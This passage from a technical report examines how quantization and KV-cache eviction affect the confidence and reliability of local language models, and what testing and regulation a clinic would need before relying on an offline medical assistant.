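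They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, on three benchmarks where the answer is a number and one where it is a category. They found that 4 bits worked best, especially with a few worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks the quantized models matched or beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older commercial models from OpenAI.

This is encouraging for a system that sorts or rates texts, but it doesn't mean that 4-bit copies have more reliable confidence than 8-bit ones, because the best setting for a task also depends on accuracy. The approach also shares the limits of temperature scaling. As the Qwen3-0.6B example showed, a quantized model may put much less of its total probability on the permitted tokens, and rescaling hides this damage. A program can check for it by recording the permitted tokens' combined probability before rescaling.

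### When the device also compresses the stored context

None of these repairs addresses KV cache eviction, a form of compression that small devices often use alongside quantization. The KV cache grows with the length of the text, so some programs shrink it by deleting the stored values of tokens that seem unimportant. Rounding weights makes the model's general knowledge less precise, but eviction can remove the specific information from the text that the model needs to answer a question.

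A model may still answer confidently after losing part of its KV cache. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, give an example in which a model with 15% of its cache left made up an office wifi password with 97.7% confidence, ten turns after the user had stated the real one. They also prove that if a program chooses which tokens to delete by a fixed rule that doesn't look at the deleted values, nothing it keeps can reliably reveal the resulting error, because the surviving cache would look the same for almost any deleted values.

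Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, trained the model to refuse when eviction had removed the evidence it needed. They used questions that require two linked facts and located the few words in the text that state each fact. They trained the model to answer if at least 80% of the tokens in every such phrase survived eviction, and to refuse if less than 30% survived in any phrase. They left out cases in between. About 2,600 examples were enough to train a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B.

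In the first test, the model received the surviving words as an ordinary prompt. The untrained model invented answers to 232 of the 366 questions whose evidence was missing, and the trained model to 7. The trained model also answered slightly more of the other 97 questions correctly, so it wasn't refusing everything. Telling the model to refuse when it lacked evidence worked less well. When 80% of the text survived, the model given that instruction refused about half of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6% to 10% for an adapter trained on several eviction methods.

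Results were much weaker with a cache that the program had actually compressed, which is what a device would use. Of the 97 questions with surviving evidence, the untrained model answered 4 correctly, and a model trained under those conditions answered 24 correctly. Even with 80% of the cache left, the trained model got 22 of 69 right and 21 wrong, and refused the rest. The overall score of 82% also credits correct refusals, and is only slightly better than the 79% a model would have scored by refusing every question.

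This training doesn't contradict Xie and Alanwar's proof. The proof covers every possible cache, while real text with a missing name often gives some sign of the gap. But the sign is easy to miss. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari deleted the key phrases and kept the text the same length, one adapter refused 57% of the questions, up from 16%, and still tried to answer the rest.

Xie and Alanwar propose a different remedy, a program that keeps the most important tokens and a random sample of the rest, drawn with known probabilities. As in an opinion survey, these probabilities let it estimate how much the dropped tokens could have changed the result. When the estimate is too high, the program goes back to the full text. In long conversations with 10% of the cache left, it answered 97% of questions about earlier statements, compared with 9% for ordinary eviction.

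On realistic tasks, the model's confidence, measured by its output probabilities, predicted failures better than the estimate did, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 compared with 0.56 to 0.57. The estimate was better at showing whether eviction had caused a failure, and so whether rereading would help.

The timing of eviction may matter more than either remedy. Xie and Alanwar found that eviction did little harm on realistic tasks if the program knew the question when it chose what to delete, even with a quarter of the cache left. When it had to delete before the question arrived, it failed on 40% to 58% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full cache. The clinic's assistant should therefore receive the question before it compresses a record, or keep the record on disk and reread it for each new question.

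### What each method needs and leaves unrepaired

| Method | Labelled data | Extra cost per question | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPQ sample text | None, apart from balancing answerable and unanswerable questions | None | Faults of the 16-bit model, remaining flips |
| Temperature scaling | Graded answers from the quantized copy | Almost none | Flips, and ranking on two-option questions |
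| Soft prompt | Up to 4,000 graded examples per dataset | 256 more positions in the prompt | Possibly calibration on new subjects |
| Short list of answers with a temperature | Graded answers to fit the temperature | Almost none | Flips, free-text answers |
| Trained refusal | About 2,600 questions with marked evidence | A small adapter | Damage from rounded weights, many wrong answers with a compressed cache |
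| Randomized eviction | None | One number per randomly kept token, and sometimes rereading | Mistakes that eviction did not cause |

The soft prompt is the same for every question, so the program can reduce the added computation by processing it once and saving the result. Training a soft prompt is more demanding. Training one for a copy of the model quantized with bitsandbytes took 14 GB of memory on an A100 and ran at 6 examples a second, so 50 passes over 8,000 examples would take about 18 hours.

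Resetting a conformal threshold, covered in an earlier section, requires graded answers, as temperature scaling does. Averaging over option orders, also covered earlier, requires no graded answers but involves running the model several times.

The clinic's main expense is the graded answers, and it can use the same few hundred to fit a temperature, set a threshold and measure AUROC. If AUROC is low, more rescaling won't help, and the money is better spent on a higher-precision copy of the model or a different confidence signal.

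Developers have to fit and test any repair on the file that people will use. Cacioli couldn't do this in the training experiment described earlier, because the software couldn't convert the retrained 16-bit models to the 5-bit format. A temperature or soft prompt fitted to a GPTQ copy needs refitting if the clinic switches to an NF4 file.

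## Evidence needed before high-stakes use

Suppose the clinic with the offline laptop chooses an 8-billion-weight model quantized to 4 bits. It wants the assistant to answer about 70% of its staff's questions and refer the rest to a colleague, and it will accept at most one wrong answer in 100 shown. The clinic can't learn from any published study whether its assistant will meet that standard, because the effects of quantization vary too much between models and tasks.

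Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to sort emergency patients into five levels of urgency. On case studies from a triage handbook, quantizing the model from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 43.1%. Those percentages correspond to 144 and 90 right answers out of 209 cases, a gap far too large to be chance. But Titu, Pavel and colleagues, in *Error‐Tolerant Multimodal Vision‐Language Models for Endodontic Triaging*, report that quantized models for dental triage kept their diagnostic accuracy within 0.5%. The clinic can't know which result its own model will resemble, so it has to test the model.

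### Testing the exact build

The clinic should test the model file it will use, with the same program, prompt and settings. Bit width alone doesn't identify a build. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.3-70B lost far more accuracy on medical exam questions at 8 bits than at 4.

The surrounding software also matters. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* tested three local models on editing hospital admission notes. Moving the system's instructions into the user's message made Llama-3-8B produce more replies the program couldn't read. Forcing every reply into a fixed format solved this but also made the model shorten the notes more. A Mistral model gave different results in identical runs, so the clinic should run its test more than once.

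The wording of a prompt can reduce accuracy more than rounding usually does. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) ran MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, at 16-bit precision and gave it research questions along with the abstracts that answered them. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 73% to 56%. When they prompted it repeatedly to keep reasoning, 13% of the answers that had been right at first became wrong.

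The clinic should therefore record the program's version, the prompt, the settings and the file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). If any of these change, the old test results may no longer apply.

### Comparing the copy with its reference

If the model has a 16-bit version, the clinic should ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one, because average accuracy would hide most of the answers that differ. The laptop may not have enough memory for the 16-bit version, but the clinic can borrow a larger machine for the test. For each question, it should record each version's answer and confidence, and whether each system would have shown its answer.

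The comparison also helps the clinic decide what to do about a mistake. If both versions give the same wrong answer with high confidence, a copy with more bits won't help. If only the 4-bit copy is wrong, a 6-bit or 8-bit copy might help.

Comparing the quantized copy's answers with the reference model's can also save expert time. Suppose clinicians have already graded the reference's answers to 300 questions, and the copy gives the same answer to 285 of them. The clinicians need to grade only the copy's other 15 answers. With free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but this is usually quicker than grading both.

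Scores based on shared wording are not enough evidence for high-stakes use, because they can stay high when a text contains a dangerous error. *Efficient and accurate medical AI* calls 4-bit quantization viable for healthcare partly because one model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text, fell only from 0.667 to 0.651. But "give 5 mg twice daily" and "give 50 mg twice daily" share four of their five words, even though the second dose is ten times the first.

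A quantized model also has to be compared with the same model before quantization. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* found that three 4-bit models running on an ordinary laptop extracted data from pathology reports much less accurately than the 16-bit models tested first. A hospital can use that result to choose between those systems, but the result measures the effect of quantization only where the models were otherwise identical.

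### Setting the threshold and reporting the result

The clinic has to choose its confidence threshold on the 4-bit build, since rounding can shift the scores. It also needs separate questions for the final test, because a threshold can look good by luck on the questions used to choose it.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* gives a rough idea of how many labelled questions this takes. For Llama-3.1-8B with a 10% error limit, the system could answer 28% of questions when the threshold was set using 50 labelled examples, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. A formal guarantee for a 1% error limit would take many more examples. The clinic can instead choose a threshold using 200 or 300 graded questions and use the final test to check whether it is strict enough.

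The clinic should report the error rate among the answers shown together with the share of questions answered, because either number can look good on its own. In the same study, a hidden-state probe on Qwen3-4B kept the error rate to 1.3%, compared with 7.0% for token probabilities, but the system answered only 5% of the questions with the probe, compared with 85% with token probabilities.

High-confidence errors need to be counted separately because a stricter threshold removes mistakes made at 0.80 confidence but not those made at 0.99, and staff are probably least likely to question an answer that looks certain. If 120 of the 300 answers shown have a confidence above 0.95 and all 120 are right, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 2.5%.

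Clinicians should also judge how harmful each error is, because an accuracy score counts all errors equally. In Lee and colleagues' handbook test, the 16-bit Qwen3-8B rated 19.1% of patients as more urgent than they were and 12.0% as less urgent. Overrating urgency wastes staff time, while underrating it can leave a very sick patient waiting.

### How many questions the test needs

If a model gives n independent answers without an error, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n. This bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. So if 300 answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers without an error.

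These figures count only the answers shown. At a 70% answer rate, getting 300 answers takes about 430 questions (300/0.7). The next table gives the numbers needed when the test finds a few errors.

| Wrong answers found | Answers for a 1% bound | Questions at a 70% answer rate | Answers for a 0.1% bound | Questions at a 70% answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 430 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 470 | 680 | 4,700 | 6,800 |
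| 2 | 630 | 900 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 1,100 | 7,800 | 11,100 |

Even a good system can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no errors in 300 answers. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, half the clinic's limit, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A clinic that expects a few errors should plan a larger test from the start. It shouldn't keep adding questions until the result passes, because each extra check of the results gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

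The questions also have to be independent. Ten wordings of the same question about a drug dose don't count as ten questions, because a model that has the dose wrong will probably fail all of them.

A single clinic can probably manage 430 graded questions, but 4,300 would require a health ministry or a group of clinics that all use the same build. If even 430 is too many, 59 graded answers with no errors would put an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. That may be enough for an assistant that only helps staff find a passage in a guideline.

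### Languages, patient groups and question types

An assistant can meet the 1% limit on average and still exceed it for patients who speak a minority language. Suppose 5% of the clinic's questions are in that language. A random sample of 430 will include about 21 of them, and the assistant will answer about 15. Even if all 15 answers are right, the true error rate in that language could be as high as 18%, so the clinic needs to collect extra questions for small groups.

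The total number of questions depends on whether the clinic tests the groups separately or in combination. Three languages, two age groups and two types of question make 12 combinations. A 1% bound for each combination takes 3,600 answers without an error, or about 5,100 questions. If the clinic needs a bound only for each language, age group and question type separately, about 1,300 questions can be enough, because each question counts toward its language, its age group and its type. This smaller test could miss a problem that affects only, say, children's questions in one language.

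Testing many groups also makes false assurance more likely. Each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so with 12 independent groups, there is a 46% chance that at least one is too low. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the clinic can divide the 5% allowed for each bound by 12, which raises the requirement to about 546 answers per group and 9,400 questions in total.

A lower answer rate in one group further increases the number of test questions needed. If the assistant answers only 40% of questions in one language, collecting 300 answers takes 750 questions. The clinic should also report answer rates by group, because a group gets little benefit from the assistant if it refers nearly all of that group's questions.

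Setting a separate threshold for each group isn't always worth it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* found that separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut Qwen3-4B's error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, but its answer rate fell from 85% to 48%. A single threshold strict enough to give the same answer rate protected the groups about as well as separate ones did. The clinic can try a stricter single threshold first.

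Evaluations need to report results separately for each question type because quantization may affect some types more than others. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that writing diagnostic text needs higher precision than choosing from fixed answers.

One test for unequal treatment doesn't require graded answers. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each emergency patient's record, changing only the patient's sex and race. GPT-4o-mini's average urgency rating was 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men, on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. The clinic could run this test on the reference model and the 4-bit copy to see whether quantization changed the gaps. Clinicians would have to interpret the results, because sex is sometimes medically relevant.

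### Who grades the answers

The arithmetic above assumes that every grade is right. If the assistant makes no mistakes but the grader wrongly rejects 1% of its answers, the clinic will count about three errors in 300 answers and wrongly fail the assistant. Accepting wrong answers is worse, because it makes the assistant look safer than it is.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* measured the effect of mistakes in the labels used to set the threshold. With 5% of labels flipped at random, Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% flipped it fell to under 9%. The study presents this as a safe way to fail, which is true of random flips because most answers are right, so most flips mark right answers as wrong. But a grader who makes the same mistake as the model will consistently mark that wrong answer as right, which could make the threshold too lenient.

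Past decisions aren't a reliable answer key either. One of Lee and colleagues' datasets used the urgency levels nurses assigned when patients arrived, some of which were probably wrong. Another used levels that experts agreed on afterwards, and the clinic should aim to do the same. Two clinicians should grade each case independently, a third should settle disagreements, and none of them should see the model's confidence.

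A second language model can do some of the sorting. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used one to grade answers against a known key, and a person who checked 200 of the grades disagreed with 2. That is accurate enough to compare models whose accuracy differs by several points, but not to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are wrong. Clinicians would still have to read every answer used to support that claim.

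### Cost, accuracy and agreement in medical questions

The clinic could use agreement among repeated answers, rather than token probabilities, as its confidence score. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested this with five of Google's open models, two of which had further medical training. The models had 1, 4 or 27 billion weights. The study used 4-bit figures only to estimate memory and speed, so its results don't show how quantization affects agreement.

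The researchers sampled five step-by-step answers to each of 7,200 four-option questions and took the most common choice as the model's answer. All five choices agreed on 15.3% of the questions the model got right and on only 0.7% of those it got wrong. The five answers included an average of 2.25 different options when the model was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. The AUROC calculated from these figures is about 0.73.

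Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula treat one or two different options as a sign of reliable knowledge, which is too generous. If half of the model's answers are right, a system that showed only unanimous answers would answer 8% of questions and get about 4% of those wrong. If it also accepted questions with two different options, it would answer 44% but get 28% of those wrong. Neither is close to what the clinic wants. The figures also pool all the models and datasets, so some of the separation between right and wrong answers may come from stronger models and easier questions.

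Measuring agreement, like the other sampling methods, is slow on a small machine. Based on the researchers' speed estimates, an 8-billion-weight model would take about a minute and a half to generate five answers of about 200 tokens each on a consumer processor.

The paper's main claim about cost is that a small model with good reference text can match a large one for about a tenth of the price. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, Gemma-3-4B reached 76.0% and MedGemma-27B 77.4%. But about $0.0013 of the larger model's estimated $0.0014 per question is a charge for medical fine-tuning, which a clinic that downloads the finished model wouldn't pay. Without that charge, the two models cost about the same. The small model's advantages for the clinic are that it fits on the laptop and responds faster.

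Public benchmark scores may overstate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions. MedGemma-27B scored 80.1% on a collection of 7,663 widely used medical questions, but 60.3% on 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, which were less likely to be in its training data. The pass mark for those exams was 65%, and the median doctor scored 70% to 80%, depending on the specialty. The clinic's test should therefore use questions that come from its own staff and have never appeared online.

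### What a test set cannot establish

Test results may not hold when the mix of questions changes. In one experiment in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, researchers set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. When they set the threshold on easy questions alone and used it on hard ones, 23% of the answers shown were wrong. A clinic's mix of questions could change in a similar way during an outbreak, or as staff learn the answers to easy questions and stop asking them.

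A silent trial tests the assistant on questions staff actually ask. The assistant runs during normal work and stores its answers, but staff don't see them, so mistakes can't affect patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. For six months, a model predicted how long each newly admitted heart patient would stay, covering 1,052 admissions. The researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays month by month.

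Predictions from that model, which was not a language model, were easier to grade because a patient's length of stay is known at discharge. Here, the clinic's experts would have to grade the stored answers. If staff ask 20 questions each working day, they would ask 430 in about a month. A trial of that length could reveal long records that overload the laptop's memory or abbreviations missing from the test set, but it would miss seasonal changes.

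Measuring what staff do with the answers requires a prospective study, in which staff use the assistant and researchers record what they do, rather than a silent trial. When the assistant tells a nurse to ask a colleague, the nurse may be the only person on duty. Staff may stop reading the referral message after seeing it repeatedly, or stop checking the answers that do appear. The study should compare the assistant with the clinic's usual way of finding answers, because an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time may still be better than an outdated handbook.

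Frequent use of a model doesn't show that it is beneficial. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a one-month pilot of a locally hosted model with 28 doctors, 64% of whom used it daily. A hospital-wide launch followed and reached 1,028 users. The study measured adoption but not clinical outcomes.

The clinical tests of quantized language models described so far used exam questions, case studies or past records. None was a silent trial or a prospective study, so the clinic would probably have to run its own trial before letting staff rely on the assistant.

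### Two standards of proof

One position is that a compressed model should meet the same absolute standard as any other model, because wrong answers harm patients whether or not the original model would have given them too. This is also the only standard available for models that have no 16-bit original. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* effectively applies it by setting a new threshold at each precision and holding every version to the same 10% limit.

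The other position is that the original model's validation also covers a compressed version if the differences between them are small enough. The main argument is that clinicians may have spent months testing the 16-bit model, and repeating that work for a copy that gives nearly identical answers could delay a useful tool. Comparing the two models doesn't require graded answers, so the clinic can run both on thousands of old questions overnight. That could reveal rare differences that a test with 430 graded questions would miss.

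The differences between the copy's answers and the parent's have to be small. Every wrong answer the copy shows is either one the parent also showed or a new one. So if the two show about the same number of answers, the copy's error rate is at most the parent's error rate plus the share of the copy's answers that are new. If the parent's error rate is at most 0.5% and 2% of the copy's answers are new, the copy's error rate could be as high as 2.5%, well over the clinic's limit. Most of the new answers may be right, but the clinic can't assume so without grading them.

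Small differences can also add up. If a developer compresses a model, updates the software and later compresses the model again, the last version may differ a lot from the one that clinicians tested, even if each version differs only slightly from the one before. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the one that clinicians tested.

The clinic should use the absolute standard to decide whether to adopt the assistant, because it measures the risk to patients directly. The comparison with the parent model is still worth running, since clinicians can grade only the new answers, reuse their old grades for the rest, and get an absolute error rate with much less work. This is valid only if the parent was tested on questions like the clinic's own, so a test in English would not be enough for a clinic whose questions are in Swahili.

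The absolute standard should depend on the job. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest an accuracy of 60% to 70% for drafts that a clinician always reviews, 75% to 85% for finding evidence, and over 90%, along with good calibration, for advice with little oversight. They stress that these figures are illustrative and that each institution has to set its own.

### How regulators treat a change of precision

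In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, with some exceptions. A manufacturer that changes an authorized device may have to apply again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of AI devices can avoid reapplying by describing planned changes in the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

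An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a move to 4 bits, the description could name the quantizer and the software, and the methods could include the tests above, with pass marks fixed in advance. This would combine the two standards of proof, because the original authorization would carry over but the compressed model would have to pass its own tests.

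The FDA's summary of the 2025 guidance does not mention quantization or numerical precision. The worked examples in the 2024 version cover products such as patient monitors, ventilator software and a tool for checking feeding tubes on X-rays. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach. A manufacturer that hasn't planned for a change of precision has to work out whether the change needs a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers when a modification still requires a new application.

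The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not mention numerical precision, so whether an unplanned switch to lower precision counts depends on its effects. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so an unplanned switch to 4 bits that lowered a triage system's accuracy by 26 points would be hard to defend as minor. A switch that the provider had planned and tested in the original assessment would normally fall outside the definition.

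The Act also treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's legal duties. A hospital that compresses a supplier's model to run on its own computers could therefore take on those duties, and it would need its own test results to argue that the change was not substantial.
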